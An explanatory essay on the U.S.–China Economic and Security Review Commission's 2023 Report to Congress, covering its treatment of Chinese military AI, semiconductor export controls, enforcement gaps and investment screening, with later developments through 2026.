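# The U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2023 Report to Congress: AI, chips and export controls

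## The Commission and how its 2023 report was made

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan, 12-member body that advises the U.S. Congress on how trade with China affects American national security. On November 14, 2023, it released its annual report, which surveys China's economy, diplomacy, law and armed forces and makes 30 recommendations. Artificial intelligence is a small part of the report. The Commission treated AI mainly as a military technology that China was building with foreign chips, and it examined how far U.S. export controls could prevent China from getting those chips. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, made AI a leading subject and included a call for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains.

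### An adviser without powers

Congress created the Commission on October 30, 2000, in that year's defense authorization act. Its charter gives it the task to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on the security implications of trade and economic ties with China. The charter lists 11 subjects for every annual report, including energy, currency policy and the safety of imported food. Several bear directly on AI: the spread of dual-use technology (goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses), the adequacy of U.S. export control laws towards China, and the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The list, which Congress last rewrote in 2014, does not include AI itself.

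The majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House each choose three commissioners for renewable terms of about two years. They first consult senior members of the armed services and tax committees, and the president pro tempore formally makes the Senate appointments. Each party's leaders therefore fill six of the twelve seats, whichever party holds the majority. Appointees must have expertise in national security and U.S.–China relations. They elect their own chairman and vice chairman, and every member has one vote.

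The Commission can hold hearings, take evidence and obtain information from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. It must submit a report to Congress by December 1 each year, in classified and unclassified form, with recommendations for Congress, the President or both. It cannot write regulations or stop shipments, and its charter does not require anyone to follow its advice or reply to it. A recommendation has effect only if Congress legislates or the executive branch adopts it.

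### Hearings, briefings and a unanimous vote

The commissioners held seven public hearings and heard 67 expert witnesses for the 2023 report, according to the transmittal letter in the Commission's *2023 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2023). The hearings covered China's military diplomacy, education system, influence operations abroad, defense technologies, legal reach, relations with Europe and economy. The Commission also received classified and unclassified briefings from U.S. agencies, the intelligence community, foreign officials and outside experts. It put what it learned from them in the public report or, where necessary, a classified annex, so readers of the public text cannot see all the evidence behind it. A delegation traveled to Belgium, Germany and Lithuania to discuss European policy towards China.

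The Commission closed its research on October 6, 2023, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. The previous year's report had also passed unanimously, according to its transmittal letter, which is reposted on an American Economic Association site. The Commission's *Errata to 2023 Annual Report* (2024) contains one factual correction, to a passage on Chinese companies in Russia that is unrelated to AI.

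The hearing that matters most here took place on April 13, 2023, and much of the testimony behind the AI and export-control material comes from it. Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew and Vice Chairman Alex Wong presided. As the transcript of the Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) shows, ten witnesses appeared on three panels:

- On China's defense modernization and research system: Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California, San Diego; Christian Curriden of the RAND Corporation; and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security.
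- On technical obstacles and breakthroughs: Kevin Pollpeter of the Center for Naval Analysis, Chad Ohlandt of RAND, Sarah Kirchberger of Kiel University and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.
- On policy tools: Cordell Hull of the National Security Institute, Martijn Rasser of the due diligence firm Datenna, and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security.

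Hull (2023) spoke from experience as acting head of the government's main export-control agency in 2019 and 2020. Allen directed a center for AI. None of the speakers came from a company that develops AI models or makes chips. The questions were about military matters from the start. Wong said the key issue was "hard military power" and which country would hold the larger share of it in the Indo-Pacific. Bartholomew cited AI as an example of commercial technology whose defense applications increasingly put the United States at risk. The finished report approached AI as a question about weapons and their parts, which is unsurprising given the speakers and opening statements.

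### Where AI sits in the report

The report has five chapters. The first reviews the year in trade, security and foreign affairs. The second covers China's use of law beyond its borders and its propaganda and influence work. The third covers China's education system and its debts. The fourth covers weapons, technology and export controls, as well as China's relations with foreign militaries. The fifth covers Europe, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

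None of the report's chapters, or the 11 sections within them, is devoted to AI. The main discussion takes up about nine of the 58 pages, excluding endnotes, of *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), the second section of the fourth chapter. AI is the third military technology covered there, after undersea warfare and then missiles and space. The section draws on the April testimony, expert consultations and open sources, and many of its figures on AI come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Elsewhere the Commission mentions AI in passing, noting that China might recruit AI specialists leaving Russia and that a few elite Chinese universities were advancing dual-use work on AI and semiconductors. The web page for the Commission's *2023 Annual Report to Congress* (2023) does not include AI in its list of topics.

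None of the report's 30 recommendations mentions artificial intelligence. The closest is number 21, which is for an evaluation of the semiconductor export controls, followed by number 18, on the export licensing system. Number 19 relates to AI indirectly. It would widen the government's power to review foreign investments in technologies favored in China's industrial plans, and the first plan it cites, the 14th Five-Year Plan, gives priority to AI.

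The commissioners marked ten of the 30 recommendations as the most important. Three concern technology: the evaluation of the chip controls, the wider investment reviews, and a framework for judging the security risk of Chinese electronic products. Three would increase transparency through corporate disclosure of exposure to China, a public database on the military and intelligence ties of Chinese partners, and stricter reporting of foreign money in universities. Another would help American courts dismiss lawsuits that Beijing or its proxies bring to silence critics. The remaining three concern defense and diplomacy: shielding U.S. military shipments in Europe from a Chinese logistics platform, training Taiwanese forces in the United States, and planning sanctions with European allies in case of a confrontation over Taiwan or more Chinese support for Russia.

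### A milder list than the year before

In November 2022 the Commission made 39 recommendations, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing's *U.S.-China Commission Unveils Recommendations for Addressing the Economic and Security Challenges*. One of the top ten was to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that gives Chinese goods the same ordinary tariff rates as those of most other countries. McMullan (2023), in *Congressional Commission's Report*, described this as the major proposal of 2022. Nothing on the 2023 list would have disrupted trade as much, and many of its items ask only for a study, a briefing or a hearing.

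Trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that the Commission, known for a generally hardline stance, appeared to have softened its calls for action. That is a fair description of the report's requests but not of its analysis, in which the commissioners wrote that the Chinese leadership "gives no sign of altering its policies" and accused it of using diplomacy to delay U.S. pressure. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, a group that favors trade protection, welcomed the report as a "sobering reality check" on the summit that President Biden and Xi Jinping had just held in San Francisco.

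Four other readers focused on whatever affected their own business, and none made AI the headline. *US-China Economic and Security Review Commission Releases Annual Report for 2023* (2023), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described the recommendations as tracking the Biden administration's existing focus on export controls, investment, trade and supply chains. *Annual Report to Congress Proposes Counters to China's Military-Civil Fusion Program*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, warned clients to expect more enforcement and fewer export licenses if Congress followed the advice. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter opened with the proposal for a single export licensing system, which the commissioners had left out of their top ten. Bochen Han of the *South China Morning Post* led with disclosure to investors and called the proposals "non-binding".

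### The terms the Commission used

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and research into military development. The Commission described three aims. "Spinning on" moves civilian technology into weapons and other military systems. "Spinning off" uses defense technology for economic growth, such as by declassifying military patents. Defense mobilization prepares industry and universities to support the armed forces, so that the PLA can use commercial equipment and civilian infrastructure. China made the policy a national strategy in 2014 and set up a central commission to run it in 2017. Local governments operate special zones where a company can win official status, receive state support and become a PLA supplier. American regulators therefore face buyers that look like ordinary software companies but may also be working for the army. The Chinese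 government has censored mentions of the policy since 2018, and the Commission judged that it probably did so to keep the firms involved off U.S. blacklists.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, has to screen such buyers. It licenses exports of dual-use goods and technology, while the State Department licenses most weapons. An exporter looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, checks whether the destination requires a license and, if it does, applies with details of the buyer and the intended use. BIS may refer the application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Disputes go up through a series of committees, and within 90 days the government must either settle the case or send it to the President. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign employee or student inside the United States also counts as an export.

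While controls of this kind depend on the product and the country, the Entity List depends on the customer. BIS uses it to name foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom nobody may send goods covered by the Commerce Department's export regulations, including low-technology consumer goods, without a license. BIS normally presumes that it will refuse applications. In July 2023 the list had 611 entries based in China, including Hong Kong, 525 of which BIS had added since January 2018. A listing still falls short of an embargo. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses involving the telecommunications company Huawei, worth up to $61 billion.

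A listed company could also try to buy from a factory outside the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes part of that gap by extending U.S. controls to goods made abroad with U.S. technology or software. Huawei is again the standard example. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made chips in Taiwan for HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. Because TSMC used American design software, the Commerce Department could require it to stop making those chips, even though neither the factory nor the customer was American, and Huawei's phone business suffered badly.

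The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. A 2018 law extended its reach to some investments that give the foreign party no control, and required notification of certain deals in critical technology. CFIUS does not review American investment in Chinese technology firms, which the Biden administration began to regulate with an executive order in August 2023.

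### The October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS went beyond naming individual customers and restricted a whole sector. Earlier policy had informally aimed to keep Chinese chipmaking two generations behind the American level. The new rules aimed to hold it where it was. The argument for such breadth was that AI and semiconductors are general-purpose technologies, useful for autonomous weapons and for simulating weapons tests as well as for civilian products, so that a control on one user or one use would miss too much. The Commission summarized the rules as five new license requirements:

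1. Exporters need a license to sell China the top-end chips necessary for training machine-learning models and building supercomputers.
2. They also need one to sell it certain advanced equipment for making semiconductors.
3. A wider foreign direct product rule applies the controls to advanced chips and supercomputers made abroad with U.S. technology, when they are for high-performance uses in China or for any of 28 firms that had helped the Chinese military with high-performance computing.
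4. Any item under the Commerce Department's export regulations, however ordinary, needs a license if the exporter knows that it will go into developing or producing chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones.
5. "U.S. persons", a term that covers citizens, green card holders, residents and companies, need a license to support the development or production of advanced chips in China.

The fourth and fifth requirements depend on what counts as an advanced chip plant, and BIS set a separate threshold for each of three kinds of chip. For logic chips, which carry out calculations, the threshold is a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometers or below. The nanometer figure is a label for a generation of technology, and a smaller figure means a newer generation. For DRAM, a computer's working memory, the threshold is 18 nanometers or below. For NAND flash memory, which stores data when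 the power is off and has its cells stacked in layers, it is 128 layers or more. These thresholds apply to the factory and its processes and do not define which finished AI chips an American company may sell to China under the first requirement.

All of them describe the rules as BIS issued them in 2022. The agency kept revising the controls after the Commission finished its research, most recently on April 11, 2024, according to *U.S. Export Controls Against China*, a summary the Washington International Trade Association published that May.

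## What the report found about Chinese AI and other military technology

In the weapons section of its 2023 report, the Commission argued that China wants to stop being a "fast follower", a country that quickly copies or adapts weapons invented elsewhere, and become a leader. For decades, Chinese firms bought, stole and reverse-engineered foreign designs. Xi Jinping wants them to invent more of their own, partly because foreign governments can cut off the parts that China imports. He also wants a "world-class" military by mid-century.

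Elsa Kania, a witness at the April 2023 hearing, argued that the PLA hopes to create "technological surprise" for the United States, meaning that an unexpected new weapon has effects large enough to matter strategically, or even to decide a war. She connected this hope with "hybrid intelligence", the PLA's idea of blending human and machine intelligence, and with projects in which commanders would direct partly autonomous weapons through brain-machine links. These are research aims, and the Commission cited no such weapon in service.

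The commissioners also doubted that the Chinese arms industry is well suited to invention. State-owned monopolies build most major weapons and earn a guaranteed 5 percent on top of their costs, so they gain little from efficiency. The officers who inspect their work are mostly recent graduates with limited technical training, and the factories pay them. Patent counts and research budgets make China look more inventive than it is, because officials have reason to inflate both. The Commission called it "an open question" whether China would come to lead the world in defense technology.

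The report found that China already leads in missiles and space. It has the world's largest and most diverse missile arsenal and fielded its first hypersonic weapon in 2020, and the Commission expected tighter export controls to make no difference to its progress. China trails in submarines. Its front-line nuclear attack submarine is reportedly about as noisy as a Soviet class from the 1970s, and American underwater sensors can still detect it, though Russian help could narrow the gap. The U.S. military leads in several AI applications, including those for aircraft, but the PLA has become competitive in computer vision (software that interprets images and video) and autonomous underwater vehicles.

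### How civilian AI reaches the army

China's progress in military AI comes largely from commercial companies, and the Commission tried to show how their work reaches the PLA. Most of the companies it discussed are nominally private, but many Chinese technology companies have a Communist Party committee that oversees appointments and management decisions, organizes political education and monitors employees. The Commission concluded that these committees keep the companies subordinate to the state, but it gave no example of a committee telling an AI company to take on military work.

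The state also supplies capital. When SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, went public in late 2021, two-thirds of the investors were state-backed entities, according to the Commission.

Surveillance work also gives such companies training data that is hard to buy. SenseTime worked with the government on tools to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, across the Xinjiang region, and BIS put the company on the Entity List in 2019 because of this work. The same program gave SenseTime hundreds of thousands of facial scans to train its models on. The Commission credited this partnership with making the company a world leader in computer vision, with image recognition and remote sensing that rival American technology. Government support has also affected research more widely. A study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that researchers at Chinese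 institutions produced more than a third of all publications on computer vision and a similar share of those on visual surveillance.

Finally, the PLA buys products through procurement contracts. In 2017 it set up the Agile Innovation Defense Unit in Shenzhen, a counterpart to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, to run technology competitions and sign contracts with short delivery times. Most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment are nonstate companies that started after 2010. 4Paradigm, a large AI company, has worked on a "battalion and company command decision-making model", which is software to help officers of fairly small units make decisions. It has also worked on software for teams of people and machines.

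American money helped 4Paradigm grow. Goldman Sachs invested in 2020, months after the company had received PLA contracts. Sequoia Capital China, then an affiliate of the Silicon Valley investor Sequoia Capital, was 4Paradigm's largest outside shareholder in 2021. BIS added 4Paradigm to the Entity List in March 2023, and Goldman withdrew as a sponsor of the company's planned share offering the next month.

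StarSee, a smaller company, illustrates the whole process better than SenseTime or 4Paradigm. It had backing from state-owned funds and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and it builds mapping algorithms that the PLA can use to identify foreign weapons and track U.S. naval forces as far away as California. The Commission documented state capital and surveillance data for SenseTime but no PLA contract. It did document PLA contracts for 4Paradigm, but the investors it named were American.

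Kania judged only that military-civil fusion was "starting to gain traction". Getting a license for military production takes six months or more, and some firms reportedly hold back technology for fear of losing their intellectual property. Civilian companies contribute most at the research stage and have little part in setting the requirements for weapons, which involves more classified information.

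### What the PLA spends and who supplies it

The section's best numbers come from CSET, whose researchers studied unclassified, public PLA procurement contracts. In 2021 they estimated that the PLA probably spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The true figure could be higher because many of the most advanced contracts are secret. An earlier CSET report had put spending in 2018 at "no more" than $2.7 billion. Given recent technical advances, the Commission thought it reasonable to suppose that spending had since passed that amount, but it had no newer estimate to support this.

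CSET also identified 273 companies that supplied the PLA with AI equipment. As of 2021, U.S. export controls and sanctions named only 22 of them, or 8 percent. Regulators working from lists of names had missed most of the suppliers that a research group could find in public records. The count doesn't measure what share of the PLA's AI purchases the lists covered, because it treats a major contractor the same as a firm that made one small sale.

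### Chips and data

The Commission's evidence that Chinese military AI depended on American chips is strong for the period it covers. CSET found 97 AI chips in public PLA purchase records as of 2020, nearly all designed by four American companies: Nvidia, Xilinx (now part of AMD), Intel and Microsemi. In September 2022, Nvidia and AMD together held 95 percent of China's market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train almost all AI models. That share covers all buyers in China, and the Commission inferred that they probably included military users. Both figures predate the October 2022 export controls, which the Commission expected to slow Chinese AI despite smuggling.

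China also lacked data about war. The Commission relied on Gregory Allen for this point, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Allen (2023) explained in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* that an AI system learns from examples, which must closely resemble the conditions in which people will use it. The United States has good AI for analyzing satellite images because its satellites photograph Russian and Chinese forces even in peacetime, and experts can label the pictures. Those pictures can't be used to train a missile's guidance computer, because the missile has different sensors and approaches its target from a different angle.

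Allen testified that China's vast surveillance data had "limited relevance for military applications", because a country at peace has few chances to record an enemy's tanks at close range. China might have no data advantage over the United States for precision missile targeting or autonomous drone navigation.

This is in some tension with the Commission's account of SenseTime, in which surveillance data drives progress in a technology with military value. Allen's testimony offers a way to reconcile the two, which is that surveillance programs help the PLA indirectly, by giving officials practice in running large AI projects and giving companies revenue, skilled staff and contacts in the security services. These benefits can last for years even if no face scans are used in weapons. Allen judged that research at SenseTime and the voice recognition company iFlytek matched or exceeded that of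 American companies in the same fields.

It is hard to tell from public sources how far the PLA has come with AI weapons. Allen warned that it generally develops them in secret, and that articles in Chinese military newspapers and journals may be exaggerated or simply a writer's opinion. He had some more direct evidence of intent from a 2018 conference, where he heard Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker NORINCO, say that "In future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting". Zeng predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. The organizers later released a transcript without the speech, and Allen suspected censorship. The PLA had also repeatedly refused the Pentagon's requests for talks on reducing the risks of military AI, such as a false alarm from an AI early warning system.

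### Talent and underwater vehicles

The Commission cited a 2019 survey of AI talent by MacroPolo, a think tank that studies China. Of 2,800 elite Chinese AI engineers, about three quarters lived outside China, and 85 percent of them were in the United States, so American employers and universities had almost two-thirds of the whole group. The survey was four years old when the Commission used it, and China was offering incentives to bring researchers home. China was also recruiting in Taiwan, where more than 3,000 semiconductor technicians, about 7 percent of the total, moved to the mainland between 2014 and 2019.

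Autonomous underwater vehicles illustrate the uses and limits of AI for the PLA. By 2019 China had 159 projects on them at more than 40 universities. The PLA Navy uses such vehicles to map the seabed and watch for foreign vessels, and it could use them to lay mines or reach undersea cables. But the largest vehicles' batteries last only 24 hours, and underwater gliders, which travel much farther, risk detection because they must surface to send their data. The software could not yet identify underwater targets reliably, and the Commission doubted that the vehicles would soon be able to engage foreign vehicles without human help. Cutting the cables near northern Taiwan would also disrupt China's own internet traffic. Even so, the Commission thought that better tracking could soon make it harder for American submarines to operate unnoticed near China.

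Eleven of this passage's 17 endnotes cite a single August 2021 article by the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, so most of the technical detail was two years old. The Commission also quoted CSET as saying that Chinese systems "have a long way to go" in antisubmarine warfare. But the endnote cites a 2020 CSET study titled "U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI", so the remark was probably about American systems or the technology in general.

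### One paragraph on language models

The report gives large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, one paragraph and a passing remark about censorship. The Commission expected the PLA to be interested in them because they could analyze data rapidly, write algorithms and produce disinformation. Most of the paragraph is about how American knowledge might reach China. Chinese firms were recruiting foreign scientists, and as of 2020 China hosted 10 percent of the AI research labs of Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Commission was especially worried about Microsoft, whose largest research base outside the United States was in China and which had exclusive access to the code underlying OpenAI's GPT-3.

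GPT-3, released in 2020, is the only language model the paragraph names, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before the Commission closed its research. The commissioners did not name a Chinese language model or compare Chinese models with American ones. The term "artificial general intelligence" does not appear in their discussion of AI or in its endnotes. They discussed AI as a way to improve particular military tasks, such as navigation, data processing and targeting, and did not discuss a race to build machines with general abilities.

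### Two spending figures that do not match their sources

The Commission wrote that "total government spending on AI development" would grow by 27 percent a year and reach $27 billion by 2026, as evidence that the Communist Party was backing its interest in AI with money. It cited an October 2022 article in the trade publication *AI Business*, "IDC: China Set to More Than Double AI Spending by 2026". IDC is a market research company, and the title doesn't mention the government, so the number is most likely a forecast for the whole Chinese market, including purchases by private companies.

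The commissioners had reason to be careful, because Allen had told them that China does not disclose what its national and local governments spend on AI. Allen estimated that carrying out the 2017 national AI plan would cost these governments tens of billions of dollars in total, and at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, then about $14.7 billion. The $27 billion figure is a market forecast and probably does not measure the government's annual AI budget. It is also not comparable to the PLA's $1.6 billion, which comes from a count of military contracts.

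The Commission also says that China "introduced" a 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) incentive program for its semiconductor industry at the end of 2022. The endnote cites a December 2022 article by Julie Zhu, whose title describes China as "readying" a $143 billion package for its chip companies. The small difference between the dollar figures probably comes from the exchange rate. But the article describes a plan and does not support the claim that China had adopted the program. The report's own next sentence refers to "these planned investments".

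Neither error overturns the Commission's argument, which depends more on contracts, chips and named companies than on national totals. But they make the Chinese state's financial commitment look more precise and settled than the evidence supported.

### Chinese models and Chinese data in 2026

The biggest change since 2023 is in language models, to which the Commission gave one paragraph. The best Chinese models now trail the leading American ones by some months. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, a joint report by the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published on November 20, 2026, found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Customers choose these models for their low cost, ease of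 customization and "near-frontier performance". The committees concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers extracted from American models. If that is right, the 2023 commissioners were correct to worry about American advances in language models reaching China, although the routes they had in mind were hacking, recruitment and corporate research labs. The committees included an annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, so questions about the army's civilian suppliers now extend to makers of language models. A strong commercial model is still weak evidence about Chinese weapons, for the reasons Allen gave about data.

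The Commission has become more worried about data. On April 30, 2026, it held a hearing on what it called China's "strategy for data dominance" (transcript in the Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). In August it published *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), an issue brief on how China manages data as an economic resource. China officially designated data a "factor of production" in 2020, alongside land, labor and capital. According to the brief, Beijing is now marshaling data to raise productivity, advance its AI goals and improve its intelligence collection and military capabilities. Reuters reported that the Commission thought this could give China an edge over the United States (Chen, *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage*, 2026).

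信報財經新聞's *USCC:中國將數據視為戰略資產 AI競賽恐佔優* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary of the brief, gives the reasoning. American AI companies have largely used up the public internet as training material for language models. China is systematically collecting business and physical-world data that nobody can scrape from websites. Its factories and industrial robots produce large amounts of high-quality data for training machines to move and handle objects, which could put China ahead in robot software for both commercial and military use.

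The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, devotes Chapter 7 to the subject, under the title "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize: How China Is Turning Data into Assets and Ammunition". Unlike in 2023, the commissioners made recommendations about AI, along with others about data. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), they want to stop data brokers from selling personal information without consent, and to ban transfers of sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with the person's consent. They also want independent security evaluations of Chinese open-weight models for certain uses, including in critical infrastructure.

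The Institute for Security and Development Policy's *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (2026) goes further in tying civilian data to war. It argues that data quality determines how well military AI works, so gathering civilian data in peacetime has military importance. Allen's objection still applies to much of that data. Face scans are unlike anything a missile encounters, so collecting more of them would not help it find a ship.

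Data from factory robots is a better candidate, because lifting parts and moving around a plant poses some of the same problems as loading or repairing equipment for an army. Allen also limited the point about satellite images and missiles to "today's technology", meaning that of April 2023. The point would be weaker if developers could adapt a model trained on broad data to a military task with only a few specialized examples. But factory data doesn't show how an enemy hides, jams sensors or shoots back, so even a large Chinese lead in robotics would not give the PLA the combat data that the Commission found it lacked in 2023.

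## How the report judged export controls and what it asked Congress to do

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that export controls could slow China's military progress but not stop it. Since 2018, BIS had added hundreds of Chinese names to the Entity List and then, in October 2022, restricted a whole industry. The Commission still judged the controls "insufficient to stem the flow" of technology, expertise and capital to China's defense sector, even when combined with investment screening and allies' efforts.

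BIS had added names to its lists much faster than technologies. A 2018 law required the agency to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies and control them where necessary. In May 2022 BIS announced that it would stop trying to identify foundational technologies, and by 2023 it had not identified any. Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS, had told the Commission in 2021 that the agency did not want to get ahead of allies in regulating technologies that were still developing.

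### Four limits

Export controls can only delay a rival, and Cordell Hull called them a "time-limited solution". Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer who testified in 2021, said Washington had moved from a policy of "deny and delay" to one of "run faster", which allows some technology to be exported on the assumption that American industry will stay several generations ahead. That policy is safe only while the lead lasts, and the Commission thought the global spread of research and production had shortened or erased the lead in many fields. BIS also tended to act after a worrying transfer had taken place, and when it acted early, Chinese firms could stockpile.

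The second limit is enforcement. A listed company can buy through a reseller or a shell company, and the Chinese government had restricted foreign access to corporate registries and cracked down on the due diligence firms that trace ownership. BIS was also short of staff. It issued 41,446 licenses in fiscal year 2021 but conducted end-use checks on only 1,030 of them, or about 2.5 percent. In these checks, officials verify who has the goods and how they are using them.

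Later figures are a little better. *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 1,509 end-use checks and 37,943 processed license applications in 2023, a ratio of about 4 percent and nearly the same as in 2013. GAO's count includes checks made before a license is granted, so the comparison with 2.5 percent is rough. The branch of BIS that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although applications had risen by 53 percent. A low rate of checks could be adequate if officials chose the riskiest shipments, but they can't do that well when they don't know who owns the buyer.

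The third limit is that the United States often can't act alone. Advanced chips were an easier case because a few countries dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in advanced photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon, and Japan supplies specialized tools and chemicals. Washington still needed both governments to adopt related controls, and neither barred its own citizens from helping China make advanced chips, as the United States did. Controls on mature technologies with many suppliers would need a larger coalition. With a young technology such as quantum computing, nobody yet knows which countries will control the crucial parts, and early controls could slow the research itself.

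Finally, the four international bodies that coordinate export controls were set up to prevent the spread of weapons, not to keep civilian technology from a country that will adapt it for its army. They cover nuclear goods, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms with dual-use items. Each works by consensus, so Russia can block decisions in the three it belongs to. A smaller group of allies could avoid the Russian veto but would still have to agree about China. Martijn Rasser testified that the main obstacle was "diverging views on the nature of the China challenge".

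### One tool, two generations of chip

The Commission's best example of these limits is the equipment that Chinese factories use to make chips. The October 2022 rules treat a logic chip plant as advanced if it makes chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. But the tools that deposit, etch, clean or measure material on a silicon wafer can usually be used for more than one generation of chip. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, pointed out that most such tools for making 7-nanometer and even 5-nanometer chips can plausibly be used at 28 nanometers.

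A Chinese buyer can therefore order the tool and declare that it is for a 28-nanometer line. The seller does not know of a forbidden use, so the sale goes ahead. Once the tool is in China, the factory can use it to make 7-nanometer chips, and BIS would have to inspect the plant to find out.

BIS had left a similar opening when it put China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), on the Entity List in December 2020. It presumed it would deny license applications only for items "uniquely required" to make advanced chips, so the presumption did not cover tools that could also make older, 28-nanometer chips. By April 2021, BIS had approved 118 licenses involving SMIC, worth up to $42 billion.

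When news broke in 2022 that SMIC had made a 7-nanometer processor, many analysts doubted that it could mass-produce them with a good yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). In 2023 Huawei released a new Mate Pro phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC processor that was evidently in mass production. Douglas Fuller of Copenhagen Business School had thought the yield was extremely low, but he changed his mind that September after industry insiders told him that Chinese plants were still getting equipment through gaps in the controls.

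The Commission gave no yield figure, and Fuller's revision depends on unnamed sources. The Commission also acknowledged that analysts may have underestimated SMIC before October 2022, in which case some of the progress came before the controls. The phone is good evidence that SMIC could make these chips in quantity, but not that it could make them cheaply. The commissioners were also inconsistent about the size of the gap. In their discussion of AI, they cited experts who put Chinese-made chips "a full three generations" behind, but here they thought Chinese plants were probably getting equipment for chips one or two generations behind.

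### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese AI developers could get advanced chips without waiting for SMIC. In Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen, vendors openly sold Nvidia's A100, which U.S. rules barred from China, for $17,700, about $7,000 more than Nvidia's suggested price. So the controls had made the chip much more expensive, but it was still available. The Commission expected smuggling to fade as the United States and its partners refined their rules. It had not faded by December 2024, when a Senate subcommittee described "vast, barely disguised smuggling networks" in China and, as Fortune (2024) reported, called the American effort inadequate.

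Renting chips was a simpler way around the controls. In March 2023 the *Australian Financial Review* reported that iFlytek, a voice recognition company on the Entity List since 2019, was training its models on rented cloud servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Renting doesn't involve shipping chips to the customer, so a rule about such shipments doesn't apply.

The Commission also reported that U.S. chip exports to China fell 50.7 percent. Trade statistics exclude smuggled chips and rented computing time, so Chinese access to computing power may have fallen by much less.

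### The argument over American investment

Export controls also don't cover much of what an investor brings to a company. The Commission set out both sides of the debate over screening outbound investment. Supporters argue that American investors want the firms they back to succeed, and so give them management advice, business contacts and knowledge of how to run advanced production. Many would start with the few technologies in which American companies hold a chokepoint, and they don't think the difficulty of building a screening system is a reason not to try.

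Skeptics expected controls on outbound investment to do more harm than good. Investors could route money through a third country, and Beijing could refuse to release information about the Chinese company. Start-ups might turn to other sources of capital, and investors might move somewhere with looser rules. Legal precedent was also a concern, because in 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi and the data company Luokung won injunctions against an American ban on investing in them after a court found the Pentagon's grounds for listing them arbitrary. Ben Joseloff, a former lead counsel for CFIUS, thought a less disruptive option was to revive proposals cut from the 2018 investment law, which would have let CFIUS review some outbound deals.

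President Biden's executive order of August 9, 2023 was narrow. It directed the Treasury to ban some investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI and to require notice of others. For AI, the Treasury first proposed to ban investment only in software designed "exclusively" for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, though it was considering "primarily" instead. The wording matters a great deal under military-civil fusion. 4Paradigm, for example, had civilian customers as well as PLA contracts, so a ban limited to exclusively military software would probably have allowed Goldman Sachs to invest in it.

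The Treasury's final rule on outbound investment took effect in January 2025, and Congress wrote outbound screening into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The Commission deserves little credit for this because, although it found existing investment restrictions inadequate, none of the four recommendations in its weapons and technology section asked for outbound screening.

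### Four requests to Congress

The Commission's first recommendation was that Congress hold hearings on a single export licensing system, which would combine the Commerce Department's dual-use controls with the State Department's controls on weapons. The Commission hoped a combined system would improve enforcement against specific buyers, especially in countries where ownership is hard to trace. It left open which technologies to include, which agency would run the system and how much it would cost industry.

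GAO's 2025 review supports the view that the export control system is fragmented. Officials at the Defense, State and Energy departments, who help review dual-use licenses, told GAO that they could not easily see all the information BIS had about a buyer. The Defense Department said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without consultation. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or did not apply.

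The Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) includes a bigger proposal, a single "economic statecraft entity" that would combine BIS, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, and parts of the State and Defense departments. The proposal does not name the State Department's arms-licensing office, which was half of the 2023 idea, but the agencies it names are only a minimum.

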